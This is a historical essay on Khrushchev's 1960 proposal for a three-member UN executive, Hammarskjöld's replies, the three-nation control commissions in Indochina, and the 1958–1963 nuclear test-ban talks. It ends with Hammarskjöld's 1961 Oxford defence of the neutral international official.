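When Khrushchev said that nobody could be an "impartial representative" of three groups, he conflated the job of a representative with that of a judge. A representative is supposed to favour the people who sent him, whereas a judge in a contract dispute represents neither party. Khrushchev was surely right that one person cannot represent three groups with opposed interests, but it does not follow that one person cannot apply a rule evenly to all of them. Each of his three members would have been openly partial, and any fairness would have had to come from the bargaining between them.

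Khrushchev's argument is much stronger where there is no clear rule to apply. The Security Council had told Hammarskjöld to act in consultation with the Congolese government, and after 5 September two men claimed to lead or control it. The resolutions contained no instructions on how to choose between them, or whether to choose at all. An official who has to decide such questions himself is making policy, and states can reasonably want a say in policy. The case for representation is therefore fairly strong for an official who decides whether to fight for Katanga, but weak for one who checks whether a country has withdrawn its soldiers by an agreed date.

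If states' interests differ too much for one person to serve them all, an executive divided among three blocs may have the same problem, since one person would have to serve all the neutral states. King Hussein of Jordan, who spoke directly after Khrushchev on 3 October, said he could only believe that Nasser's United Arab Republic was aiming at his country's destruction. Jordan belonged to none of the Western military blocs, yet Hussein rejected neutralism and said he stood with the free world. Yugoslavia had a communist government but was acting with the neutral states. It is not clear who would have spoken for either country, and a small state whose neighbour controlled its group's seat might have been worse off than under a single Secretary-General.

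That afternoon János Kádár of Hungary, a Soviet ally, suggested that the UN exclude any former colonial power from its work on the liberation of the country it had ruled. This would deal with partiality by excluding an interested party, as courts do when a judge has a stake in a case, whereas Khrushchev's plan would have included all the interested parties.

### Whether the three could agree

Khrushchev knew that people expected a three-member executive to be paralysed. He replied that its members would have to consider the interests of all three groups, because their task would be to take wise decisions that guaranteed peace. This described what the members ought to do, but he did not explain what would happen if they failed to agree, or what would make them agree when their governments could not.

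Khrushchev's second, more realistic reply was that the Western powers could no longer impose decisions on the rest of the world by force, so decisions that suited only them were pointless. If he was right, a veto would do no harm, because it would block only decisions that could never have taken effect. He warned that socialist and neutral states would refuse to recognise decisions that harmed them and would rely on their own strength. Moscow had already stopped dealing with Lie, so this threat was also a reasonable prediction.

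Events in the Congo do not support this second reply. Khrushchev complained that Hammarskjöld's one-sided decisions had taken effect without Soviet consent and had helped to bring down Lumumba. He also claimed that under a differently constituted Secretariat and Council, the UN's forces would have thrown the colonialists out and let the Congolese parliament and government work normally. It is hard to see how, since a Western member could have refused to order an attack on Katanga, just as a Soviet member could have refused to close the airports.

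One of these refusals would have let Lumumba fly in his troops, and the other would have let Tshombe keep his state. A three-member executive would have been less likely to do something that one bloc strongly opposed, but its inaction would still have helped one side.

Khrushchev's other remarks that autumn suggest that he did not expect rivals to agree just because they were put together. In his speech of 3 October he mocked the idea of locking him and Eisenhower in a room until they agreed on disarmament. He said that if the Americans did not want an agreement, no smoke would come out of the chimney, as it does when the cardinals have elected a pope. In Moscow on 20 October he complained about delegates who sat in the Assembly only to vote as their governments had told them. He said that such a man was like a robot or an automatic machine tool, and that nobody could influence his thinking.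 A member of the proposed executive who answered to one bloc might easily have behaved the same way.

The three members would not have needed to be so rigid. They would have worked together every day on practical questions, many of them minor, and a member with some freedom could have traded a concession on one for help with another. But that freedom would have weakened the guarantee, because the more a Soviet member could compromise on his own judgment, the more Moscow would have had to rely on his conscience, though it would at least have chosen him.

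### Hammarskjöld's replies

Hammarskjöld replied on 26 September and again on the afternoon of 3 October, a few hours after Khrushchev told the Assembly that Hammarskjöld should have the courage to resign. In the second reply, recorded in the United Nations' *883rd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he again put the institution above the person who held the post: "The man does not count; the institution does." He said a Secretary-General should leave if he weakened the executive and stay if the executive needed him.

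Hammarskjöld admitted that the Soviet refusal to work with him seemed a strong reason to resign. But the Soviet Union had also made clear that it would not elect a successor, and would insist on an arrangement that in his experience would make an effective executive impossible. If he resigned, he would "throw the Organization to the winds". He said that the great powers did not need the UN to protect them but all the other states did, and that he would stay for the rest of his term if those states wished it.

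The Assembly gave Hammarskjöld an ovation. A Swedish collection of speeches reprints the text as Hammarskjöld (1960), *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov*, with a note that the speech was unusually short and sharp for him, as he normally wrote for readers and in cautious diplomatic language. *Dagens Nyheter* wrote the next day that his tone left no doubt of his indignation.

Hammarskjöld responded effectively to the demand that he resign, but weakly to the argument for replacing the office. He gave no details of the experience that had convinced him that three people could not run the executive. He also did not say who should command an international army or explain how one person could be fair to both blocs, a question he answered at length the following May.

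In one respect, Hammarskjöld moved closer to Khrushchev's position than he may have intended. By promising to serve "in the interest of all those other nations", he almost described himself as the smaller states' representative against the great powers. A good defence is that weak states benefit most from rules that apply to everyone, so an official can serve them by being impartial. But Lumumba's government also represented a weak state, and it had asked for protection and ended up without an army, a radio station or an airport.

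### The neutral governments and the Charter

Hammarskjöld asked the countries that had become independent since the war to judge his work in the Congo for themselves. An unusual number of their leaders were in New York, and several agreed with part of Khrushchev's complaint, but Khrushchev found little support among them for a three-member executive.

Nkrumah spoke on 23 September just before Khrushchev, so he was not responding to the plan. He thought the UN was wrong to try to be neutral at all. According to the United Nations record, he said it could not preserve law and order and also "be neutral between the legal authorities and the law breakers". As a result, UN commanders had used Ghana's own troops, sent at Lumumba's request, to keep Lumumba away from his radio station. But he called these troubles growing pains and said it would be entirely wrong to blame the Security Council or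 any senior official.

Nkrumah wanted to hand the Congo operation to the independent African states, with a united African command responsible to the Security Council. This would have changed who carried out the mandate but not the Secretary-General's post. He also proposed that a future revision of the Charter create a permanent African seat on the Council. Khrushchev told Nasser that Nkrumah's speech was the best at the Assembly so far, although it did not completely match the Soviet position.

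Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, responded to the plan on the morning of 3 October. According to the United Nations record, he agreed that the organisation had favoured Europe and the Americas from the start and had become more unbalanced as Asian and African countries joined. He wanted Belgian soldiers out of the Congo and its parliament back at work. But he did not want to weaken the executive when it had to make frequent and rapid decisions. An executive that "pulls in different directions", he said, could not act adequately or quickly. He thought the Assembly or the Council should set broad policy and then give the executive authority to act within it.

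Nehru also responded to the question about disarmament, suggesting that several special commissions under the UN might share the new responsibilities. He did not say who would sit on them or who would command an army, so he left Khrushchev's worry largely unanswered. Still, his suggestion would have allowed collective control of the most dangerous task while leaving a single Secretary-General in charge of the rest.

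Nasser criticised the UN's conduct in the Congo more severely than Nehru did, but the notes of his talk with Khrushchev do not show him endorsing the three-member plan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, joked at the meeting that they still had to convince Mahmoud Fawzi, his Egyptian counterpart. Khrushchev claimed that Sukarno, the Indonesian president, agreed with him on the narrower point that the UN's organs were out of date. Ghana, India, Indonesia, the United Arab Republic and Yugoslavia acted together that week, but on a draft resolution asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev to renew contact with each other. Hussein, who had already taken the Western side, saw the attack on the Secretary-General's powers as a barely concealed attempt to destroy the UN.

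Even with their support, the plan would have needed a change to the Charter, because Article 97 provides for one Secretary-General. Under Article 108, an amendment requires the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members, and then ratification by two thirds of member states, including every permanent member of the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and the Nationalist government on Taiwan could therefore each have used the founders' veto, which Khrushchev admired, to stop the plan alone. Nasser told Khrushchev on 24 September that the American and British foreign ministers had already come out against it.

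Nehru also wanted changes to the UN's structure, but he thought that amending the Charter then would start too many quarrels. He advised the Assembly to adapt the UN's machinery within the existing Charter, and suggested that Hammarskjöld consider what organisational steps would help. This left room for changes among the Secretary-General's senior staff, which did not require ratification.

### Moscow's motives

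The plan could not pass without Western consent, so people had good reason to suspect that Khrushchev had another purpose. He had just lost the argument over the Congo in the Assembly, and the plan let him blame that defeat on a biased system. It also let him offer the neutral states a third of the executive, in front of many leaders whose countries had only just joined the UN. Talk of propaganda did not embarrass him, and when Western critics said that his disarmament proposals were meant for show, he replied in his Moscow speech that he would go on making propaganda for peace.

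Khrushchev's historical explanation was also rather weak. He said that the UN's structure had suited the world of 1945 but not that of 1960. But the socialist governments of Eastern Europe and China were all in power by the end of 1949, and the Soviet Union had agreed to Hammarskjöld as sole Secretary-General in 1953. The main change since then was the arrival of new African and Asian members. By Khrushchev's count, sixteen African countries had become independent in 1960 alone. That could explain a demand for more neutral influence, but it hardly explains why the socialist states suddenly needed their own executive member.

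Khrushchev, however, made the same case outside his Assembly speeches. He told Nasser that he would happily vote for an executive of Hammarskjöld, Fawzi and Gromyko. Fawzi pointed out that the Western powers would never accept him alongside Gromyko because they knew the two were old friends, which suggests that the neutral member would not have reassured everyone.

Khrushchev returned to the subject in February 1961, a month after Lumumba's murder, in notes for a letter to Asian and African governments. In *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (Khrushchev, 1961), dictated for the Communist Party's Central Committee, he accuses Hammarskjöld of killing Lumumba by allowing it to happen. But he says that under the existing structure any Secretary-General, "Hammarskjold or someone else", would be a stooge of the colonial powers. He denies wanting the socialist countries to dominate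 the UN and insists that no other group should dominate them. He says he does not know whether the other governments will understand this, but that the Soviet Union will not yield in any case.

These notes are better evidence of Khrushchev's beliefs than a public speech, but weaker than a truly private document, because he was rehearsing what he wanted foreign governments to read. He told his staff to leave out insults so that nobody would have an excuse to reject the letter. Still, the notes make it unlikely that he proposed the plan only to get rid of Hammarskjöld. If that had been his only aim, he could have asked for a friendlier successor, and the neutral states might have helped him find one.

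Khrushchev probably believed his argument and also chose a convenient time to make it. The Congo had given him a practical reason, since the Soviet Union had voted for a UN operation there and then found that it could not control it. An executive with a Soviet veto would have prevented this from happening again and given Moscow a permanent hold over everything the UN did.

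## Three-bloc control of inspectors in Indochina and the test-ban talks, 1954 to 1963

When Khrushchev proposed a three-member executive in 1960, a body with one member from each bloc had already been supervising ceasefires in Indochina for six years. The Geneva conference of 1954 ended France's war there and left Vietnam divided between a communist North and an anti-communist South. It also created control commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each made up of communist Poland, anti-communist Canada and neutral India. Each country supplied a third of the personnel, according to a history page at Clemson University, and India provided the chairman.

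### India, Canada and Poland

The ceasefire agreement for Vietnam let the commission settle most questions by majority vote, but required unanimity in decisions on the violations most likely to restart the war, such as an incursion by one side's forces into the other's zone. A single member could block a formal decision on these violations, but the commission then had to send majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference, so they would still learn what the other two members had concluded.

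Officers from all three countries served together on the inspection teams. The agreement placed fixed teams at seven points in each half of Vietnam and let mobile teams travel freely near the borders, the coast and the demarcation line. The mobile teams needed the consent of the army they were inspecting to go anywhere else. The commission was also very small. Canada's military contingent in Vietnam peaked at 82 in July 1955, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, and had fallen to about 20 by the start of 1970.

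Poland usually defended the North and Canada increasingly defended the South, so India's vote often decided the outcome. In a special report of June 1962, India and Canada found, with Poland dissenting, that the North had sent armed men and weapons into the South to attack its government. The report also found that the South had accepted more American military aid than the agreement allowed. In February 1965, after American aircraft had bombed the North, India joined Poland in reporting the raids. Canada dissented because it thought the report ignored the North's part in the war.

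This is some evidence that a neutral member can vote against either side. It does not prove that India was impartial, because India had its own interests. India was close to war with China in the summer of 1962, and it valued Soviet friendship in 1965.

Access was probably a worse problem for the commission than voting, since two members could agree that something needed investigating and still have no way to get in. In the 1962 report it complained that since December 1961 the South had persistently refused to let the commission's teams inspect military equipment they could see arriving. Much of the North's traffic to the South went through Laos, far from any fixed team.

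The commission that supervised the Korean armistice of July 1953 had four members and no chairman to break a tie. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice called all four neutral, meaning only that their forces had not fought in Korea. The two pairs often disagreed about what their teams had found. The UN Command accused the other side of bringing in weapons and obstructing inspectors, and in 1956 it made the teams leave the South. Inspection soon stopped in the North too.

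### The administrator of a test ban

On 31 October 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Geneva on a treaty to end nuclear tests. Other countries could detect most tests from a distance, but they could not always use seismic data to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors might have to visit the site, so the three governments had to agree on who would send them.

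Soviet leaders had long doubted that inspection could work. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) quotes Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, defending a new disarmament plan in May 1955: "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The plan included a test ban under an international commission, but over the next year the Soviet government began to deny that a ban needed special machinery.

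Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, reconstruct the test-ban talks from the conference records and interviews with many of the participants. The Western governments proposed 160 to 170 monitoring stations around the world, each with a staff of 61. The land stations alone would have needed about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. A Control Commission, with the three nuclear powers as permanent members, would have directed the system, and a single Administrator under it would have handled daily operations.

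The Administrator was to prepare the budget, hire staff and oversee inspections. He had no real choice about when to inspect under the original Western plan, because the treaty would set criteria in advance and inspectors would go wherever an unexplained event met them. His mandate was therefore much tighter than Hammarskjöld's in the Congo. He would still have had some discretion, since the West also wanted him to choose the station sites and order special flights to collect air samples.

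The first Soviet plan had no chief executive. Each country's own citizens would run the stations on its territory, with one or two foreign "controllers" watching them. The Commission would consider each suspicious event separately, and an inspection would need the consent of all three nuclear powers. Like Hankey's plan for the League, the Soviet plan did not require anyone to be impartial. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, liked to say that the West and the Soviet Union would control each other.

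### What Moscow had accepted by 1960

By March 1959 the Soviet Union had agreed that an Administrator might be necessary, after the Western governments promised that he would be subordinate to the Commission and that all three nuclear powers would have to approve his appointment. The two sides later agreed that he should treat his task as international and represent neither side. Jacobson and Stein note that the negotiators took this to mean he would probably come from an uncommitted country.

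Moscow also wanted its own people close to the administrator. In December 1959 it asked for two deputy administrators, one from each side, who would help prepare his decisions. In July 1960 the three governments settled on five deputies: a first deputy from an uncommitted country and two from each side. They could not agree on who would appoint the deputies. The arrangement resembled the reform Nehru hinted at that October, with one person in charge and a more balanced senior staff.

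Negotiators at the test-ban talks made similar progress on the veto. In January 1959 the Soviet Union had listed seven kinds of decision that would need its consent, including any decision to send inspectors. By that November it had dropped or offered to drop almost all of these demands. It would give up its veto over inspections if the West accepted a fixed annual limit on their number. This was a sensible trade, because a limit on inspections gives a government less to fear from an official's bad decisions about them.

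The two sides still disagreed about the make-up of the seven-member Commission, which would include the three nuclear powers. The West proposed three Western states, two from the Soviet side and two neutrals, while Moscow wanted three from each side and one neutral. The Soviet formula would have let the one neutral state decide whenever the two sides disagreed on a question settled by majority vote. Moscow was apparently willing to accept this in 1959 and 1960, at least on matters that its veto or the quota did not already cover.

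The two sides also agreed in principle that each station's staff would be one-third Soviet, one-third British and American, and one-third from other countries. Moscow wanted the last third split equally between Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted states. The Western governments refused to write this into the treaty, partly because some countries did not fit neatly into any group. Jacobson and Stein conclude that by mid-1960 disagreements about the control organisation were no longer the main obstacle to a treaty.

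### The demand for a three-member council

The talks resumed on 21 March 1961, two months after John F. Kennedy became president. Before the Western delegates could present their new proposals, Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union no longer accepted a single Administrator. It wanted a three-member Administrative Council, with one member each for the Soviet bloc, the Western bloc and the neutral states. He cited Hammarskjöld's conduct in the Congo and, according to TIME, said that Moscow would never again be "caught with a neutral" as it had been at the UN.

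When Western delegates asked whether the council would need unanimity, Tsarapkin never gave a clear answer, saying that its members would "act in agreement". The Western governments reasonably took this to mean a veto, since a council that could outvote the Soviet member would have given Moscow less protection than it wanted.

Washington and London objected mainly that the Soviet member of a three-member test-ban council could stop an inspection of the Soviet Union. Robert Menzies made the same point to Australians that year in *Statement by the Prime Minister*. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, argued that the veto would make the control machinery pointless. Washington and London also feared that accepting such a council would make it harder to refuse one at the UN.

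The West had another reason for wanting an official whom no party could block. If the Soviets cheated, its only real response would have been to resume its own tests. Jacobson and Stein report that Western officials dreaded knowing about a violation they could not prove, because they thought the public at home and in neutral countries would expect solid evidence. Washington could have learned what it needed to know from an American-run inspection, but a neutral finding would have been far more convincing to India or Sweden.

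The new Western draft treaty of April 1961 kept the single Administrator and still did not specify how the last third of the station staff would be divided, but it made concessions on the Commission, which it enlarged to eleven members, four from each side and three neutrals. Tsarapkin accepted this composition. The draft also gave each nuclear power a veto over the total budget. On 30 August the United States offered to let any seven of the eleven members dismiss the Administrator.

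This last offer partly answered Moscow's complaint about Hammarskjöld, whom nobody could remove. Either side's four members could have dismissed the Administrator with the votes of the three neutrals and none from the other side. An Administrator who wanted to keep his post would have had to avoid appearing to favor either side, although he might have become too timid to order an unpopular inspection. The delegates never discussed the offer, because that evening Moscow announced that it would resume testing.

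### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy hoped to find some flexibility when he met Khrushchev in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. According to TIME, Khrushchev told him, "This is a basic Soviet position and not negotiable." He argued that the Congo had shown why the control organisation needed three heads. A Soviet memorandum of 4 June, which Menzies quotes, made the remark to Lippmann a formal position: "there do not and cannot exist neutral men".

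The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the account Kennedy gave of the meeting soon afterwards. Khrushchev had told him that control in such circumstances was a form of espionage, and that serious inspection was impossible until the powers had decided on general and complete disarmament. Khrushchev also urged him to merge the two sets of talks. Kennedy thought this would be wrong, and concluded that the Soviets had lost interest in a test ban, perhaps because of pressure from China.

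The Soviet memorandum implied that Moscow would drop its demand for a three-member council if the powers settled the test ban and general disarmament together. This offer is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can be neutral. General disarmament would have needed many more inspectors than a test ban, and Khrushchev had told the Assembly in October that it would also need an international army, so a biased official in charge would have been more dangerous. The offer makes better sense if Moscow's main worry was secrecy, since a disarmed country would have had fewer military secrets for an inspector to find.

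Moscow may also have wanted to delay the treaty. The Soviet test series that began on 1 September must have taken at least six months to prepare, so Jacobson and Stein think work on it was well under way by 21 March. In April John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote that the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid a prompt agreement, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. According to the Soviet record of their talk in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, Khrushchev told McCloy in July that Soviet scientists wanted to build a bomb equal to 100 million tons of TNT and needed test explosions for it.

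The demand for equal representation was older than the new test series and the Congo crisis. *The diplomacy of disarmament* (Nogee, 1960) describes how the Soviet Union began objecting to Western majorities on disarmament bodies in 1957. When the Assembly enlarged its Disarmament Commission to 25 members, 16 of them American allies, Moscow boycotted it. By 1959 Moscow had secured a separate committee with five members from each side. It had also tried from the beginning to limit the Administrator's freedom, and Jacobson and Stein see the three-member council as only a small step beyond its earlier demand for deputies. Moscow probably had a genuine grievance and was also using it to stall.

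The Soviet Union's later behaviour suggests that it cared more about controlling entry to its territory than about whether inspectors were neutral. In April 1962 eight neutral governments suggested a commission of scientists, possibly from neutral countries. The commission could ask a suspected state for information, and that state could invite it to visit. Moscow accepted this as a basis for talks, but it read the invitation as optional, which would let it keep the scientists out. According to United Nations records, it also accused the West of using the neutrals' plan as cover for the draft treaty of April 1961.

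The Soviet Union was also more flexible about other countries' territory. In July 1962 it joined a new agreement on Laos, which kept the commission of India, Canada and Poland. The commission's conclusions on violations had to be unanimous, but a majority could decide to open an investigation if the Laotian government agreed. In Laos, the Soviet Union therefore gave up the veto over starting an inquiry that it had demanded for itself a year earlier.

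### The number of inspections

The two sides also disagreed about how many times a year inspectors could enter the Soviet Union, and this dispute would have remained even if they had found an Administrator everyone trusted. Khrushchev said at Vienna that more than three inspections a year would be espionage. The United States had asked for 20. On 29 May 1961 it offered a sliding scale, with 12 inspections if the stations located no more than 60 sizeable seismic events on Soviet territory in a year, and one more for every five events above 60, up to a maximum of 20 inspections at 100 events.

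Khrushchev sometimes described the Western demand inaccurately. The Press reports that he told Lippmann in April that the West wanted "21 or perhaps 19" inspections a year, which he called a demand for complete reconnaissance of the Soviet Union. Those were the old and new Western figures for permanent monitoring stations on Soviet soil. But the stations would also have put foreigners inside a very secretive country, so the mistake does not make his worry unreasonable.

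The gap later narrowed. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and by early 1963 the United States had come down to seven. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer* records one explanation Kennedy gave for why the two sides did not agree on a number in between. A Soviet negotiator had somehow gathered from Arthur Dean, the American delegate, that the United States would accept three. The Americans called this a misunderstanding, possibly caused by language. By June 1963 Khrushchev had taken offence and apparently withdrawn his offer.

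### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented figures shows how much the voting rule could matter. Suppose the stations record a suspicious event on Soviet soil and three officials vote on whether to inspect it. The Western member approves with probability 0.9, the neutral member with probability 0.6 and the Soviet member with probability 0.05, each independently.

If the neutral official decides alone, an inspection takes place 60% of the time. If all three must agree, the chance is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05, or about 3%. Under majority rule, an inspection can come about in four ways:

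- The Western and neutral members approve and the Soviet member refuses: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 51.3%.
- The Western and Soviet members approve and the neutral member refuses: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.8%.
- The neutral and Soviet members approve and the Western member refuses: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.3%.
- All three approve: 2.7%.

These add up to about 56%, close to the result for the neutral official alone. The Western and Soviet members usually cancel each other out, so the neutral member decides, much as India did in Vietnam. If Khrushchev really believed that nobody could be neutral, majority rule would therefore not have helped him much, and he needed unanimity.

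Requiring unanimity would have made cheating much safer. If the Soviet Union had carried out five secret tests and each had produced a suspicious event, it would have had an 87% chance of escaping inspection every time, compared with about 1% if a neutral official had been in sole charge.

The example so far assumes that the neutral member treats both countries alike, which Khrushchev denied. Suppose instead that he leans towards the West and approves 90% of inspections on Soviet soil but only 30% on American soil. The other two members swap probabilities on American soil, where the Western member approves 5% of inspections and the Soviet member 90%.

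| Who must approve | Even-handed neutral, either country | Biased neutral, Soviet soil | Biased neutral, American soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neutral official alone | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Any two of the three | 56% | 82% | 30% |
| All three | 3% | 4% | 1% |

With this biased official, both the single post and majority rule would be very unfair to the Soviet Union. Unanimity would treat the two countries almost equally, but only because inspectors would hardly ever visit either. Only a government that feared spying more than secret tests could sensibly prefer unanimity.

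The example also leaves out the fact that the three members would all see the same seismic records. A very clear signal would make each of them more likely to approve, so their votes would not be independent. They could also trade favours, with the Soviet member accepting one visit in return for the cancellation of another. The 60% figure implies more freedom for the neutral official than the original Western plan allowed, since the criteria in that treaty would have settled most cases. He might still have bent the criteria, but both sides could have compared his decisions with the text.

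### The treaty of 1963

In the end the three governments banned the tests they could monitor on their own. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had already proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, with no international control, on 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet test series began. Khrushchev rejected it. In November the Soviet Union proposed a similar ban that also covered tests under water and in outer space, together with a moratorium on underground tests. The West refused, partly to keep the option of answering the Soviet series with its own tests.

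On 5 August 1963, the three foreign ministers signed a treaty in Moscow that prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions if their radioactive debris stayed within the borders of the country that carried them out. Each government would watch the others with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no Administrator, council or inspectors.

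The treaty did keep one veto for each of the three powers, a veto over amendments, which protects them from new obligations. It contains no procedure for investigating violations, so there is no investigation for them to block. A government that suspects a violation has to judge its own evidence and persuade other countries by itself.

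## Hammarskjöld's defence of the neutral official, May 1961

In April 1961, about three weeks after Tsarapkin demanded a three-member council at the test-ban talks, Khrushchev told Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". This was a broader claim than any he had made about the Congo. Hammarskjöld had largely passed over the argument in the Assembly the previous October, but he answered it in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May.

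### The interview at Sochi

Lippmann and his wife visited Khrushchev for eight hours on 10 April at his villa on the Black Sea. Time reported that the visit included food, wine and badminton. Lippmann's account appeared in the New York Herald Tribune a week later. Hammarskjöld placed the interview in Moscow, but The Press places it in Sochi.

Hammarskjöld knew the sentence about neutral men only from Lippmann's article, and much of the meaning readers found in it came from Lippmann. Lippmann took it to mean that the Soviet Union would cooperate internationally only if it had a veto over administration as well as policy. He also concluded that Moscow no longer believed in an impartial civil servant, and that the "political celibacy" the British expected of their officials was a fiction in international affairs. Hammarskjöld left open whether Lippmann had summed up the Soviet view correctly,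 but said that the attitude was in any case common in "many political quarters, communist and non-communist alike".

Lippmann's report was probably accurate. The Soviet memorandum of 4 June made the same claim in almost the same words. According to the US State Department record, Kennedy told congressional leaders two days later that Khrushchev had insisted at Vienna that there was no such thing as a neutral person. Kennedy's account is second-hand too, although he had the American minutes with him and read parts of them aloud.

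Khrushchev's meaning is less clear. Almost everyone has political sympathies, and Hammarskjöld never denied it. He tried to refute the stronger claim that nobody can keep those sympathies out of official decisions. But even if he succeeded, Khrushchev could still maintain that Moscow had no way of knowing which officials kept them out.

### Two meanings of neutrality

Hammarskjöld spoke in the Sheldonian Theatre after receiving an honorary doctorate. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Dag Hammarskjöld’s 1961 Oxford lecture* quotes that day's Daily Express, which joked that Oxford was the home of lost causes and that he was the prophet of the most thoroughly lost one. Hammarskjöld meant the lecture as a legal argument, and insisted that Oxford University Press print all 44 of his footnotes. It was also a personal defence. Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who worked closely with him on it,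 later wrote that the charges of bias had deeply affected Hammarskjöld because he saw them as an attack on his integrity.

Hammarskjöld first distinguished two things that critics might mean by neutrality. One was that an official should never take a stand on a political question, even when the Assembly or the Council has given him a task that requires it. He replied that this demand conflicts with the Charter, which allows those bodies to give him such tasks. The other was that he should carry out the task "wholly uninfluenced by national or group interests or ideologies", an obligation Hammarskjöld accepted completely. On his view, an official who closes an airport during a struggle for power has taken a stand but may still have acted neutrally.

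The League had seldom needed this distinction because its staff tried to avoid contested decisions. Like the Swedish delegate's argument in September 1960, the distinction is a reply to critics who judge an official by results alone. But it shifts the dispute from what the official did to what influenced him, which is much harder for others to see.

Hammarskjöld said that governments that distrusted international officials could either reduce the Secretariat's work to what it had been under the League, or leave the work as it was and put the officials under "special constitutional controls". He thought the first would be a step backwards. Khrushchev's three-member executive was obviously such a control, though Hammarskjöld did not name it. He pointed out that the San Francisco conference had rejected a divided executive, but he did not consider controls short of a veto that a distrustful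 government might reasonably want, such as an independent review of disputed decisions or a procedure for dismissing the Secretary-General.

Hammarskjöld discussed a proposal to staff the Secretariat mainly with officials on loan from their governments. He thought such officials did valuable work, provided the Secretariat did not give them tasks in which their nationality would embarrass them or the parties. But because their future careers would depend on their governments, he feared that the Secretariat would struggle to remain an international body if they made up more than about a third of its staff.

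This worry was sensible, but it complicates his defence of the individual official. If integrity were enough, a seconded diplomat with integrity would be as reliable as anyone else. Hammarskjöld evidently thought integrity also needs protection, and that people behave better when no government controls their next job. He agreed with Khrushchev more than either man admitted, since both thought an official's position affects his decisions.

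### When the Council cannot decide

Hammarskjöld next explained why an official cannot avoid political choices by sticking to his instructions. Some mandates are fairly precise. In June 1958, for example, the Security Council told him to send observers to Lebanon to make sure that no people or weapons were crossing the border illegally. Others express only "the bare minimum of agreement attainable". In April 1956, for example, the Council asked him to arrange whatever measures he thought would reduce tension along the Palestine armistice lines. Events can also make a fairly precise resolution controversial, as the split in the Congolese government did.

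Hammarskjöld agreed that he must consult the Council again whenever feasible, as he had over Katanga. Often, however, no solution can get the necessary votes. Governments may see this in advance, decide that a meeting would be futile, and leave the Secretary-General to solve the problem "at his own risk". This can suit them, because they avoid a difficult vote and can blame him afterwards.

He could also do nothing until the Council decided. Hammarskjöld admitted that this was tempting, since it would spare him criticism, but argued that the law did not allow it. A resolution remains in force until the body that passed it decides otherwise, and an official may not ignore it because some members dislike how he would have to apply it. He asked whether he should have abandoned the Congo operation because almost any decision about the Force's composition or role would have displeased somebody.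 If he had accepted such objections as a reason not to act, any state that lost a vote could have undone the result by objecting to every practical step.

Hammarskjöld could have added that inaction can also benefit one side, as it benefited Tshombe in August 1960. But if doing nothing is a choice that needs justification, then the decision to stand aside when Mobutu pushed out the politicians needed it too. Hammarskjöld had reasons for that decision, but the Oxford lecture contains no test for deciding when a mandate requires restraint and when restraint is the "easy refuge" he warned against.

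Officials can hold back too often even if they have no ideological preference. Hochschild, who wrote about Hammarskjöld's values while working at the UN, says that much of the organisation can drift towards caution or inaction when governments disagree or powerful interests need confronting.

### How law and advice narrow the choice

Hammarskjöld said that in settling such questions the Secretary-General should rely as little as he could on personal judgement, and that he was not "a kind of delphic oracle". He should start with the principles of the Charter, which every member state has accepted, and then look to international law, earlier resolutions and precedent. He should also remember that his own decisions might become precedents.

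The Congo is a good example of how this could work. Before the Council voted on 13 July 1960, Hammarskjöld told its members that he would follow rules developed for the UN force sent to Egypt in 1956. The Council later approved his fuller account of them. The rules already existed, and he announced them almost two months before Kasavubu and Lumumba tried to dismiss each other, so he cannot have designed them to help either man. An official who commits himself to a rule this early has much less chance to favour anyone. But Hammarskjöld admitted that these rules left "wide gaps", and they did not cover the decision to close the airports and the radio station.

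The law also gave less definite answers than this method might suggest. Schachter (1962), in *Dag Hammarskjold and the Relation of Law to Politics*, described Hammarskjöld, his former chief, as treating legal principles as criteria to be weighed, since they could not settle concrete cases automatically. Bring, drawing on the same article, says Hammarskjöld saw a tension between principles and practical needs and tried to take account of both. This is probably a wise way to run a peacekeeping operation, but two honest people can weigh the same principles differently. In the Congo, one could emphasise the promise to assist the lawful government and another the duty to stay out of internal conflicts.

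Where the law gave no clear answer, Hammarskjöld relied on consultation. He spoke often and privately with member states' permanent missions in New York. He also consulted advisory committees for the forces in Egypt and the Congo, which brought together the governments most directly concerned and included different political positions. The Assembly had created the committee for Egypt, while Hammarskjöld himself created the one for the Congo, which the Assembly later recognised.

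Like Khrushchev's plan, these committees required the executive to listen to governments that disagreed. But their members could only advise, so Hammarskjöld could act quickly when they were divided, a freedom Moscow wanted to take away.

He hoped that such talks would give him "the representative opinion of the Organization". That seems optimistic for questions on which the Council itself could not agree, though governments will sometimes tolerate in private what they would not vote for in public. Privacy made honest advice more likely, but it also prevented everyone else from checking whose advice he had taken.

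### Neutral actions without neutral people

Even after all this, Hammarskjöld said, some decisions would still depend on personal judgement, and the last safeguard was integrity or, "if you please, a question of conscience". The official, he said, could have sympathies and ideals and did not have to be "a neuter", but he had to know what his sympathies were and check himself constantly so that they did not affect what he did. He had done his duty if he knew that he was free of their influence and had followed only the organisation's rules and aims and recognised law.

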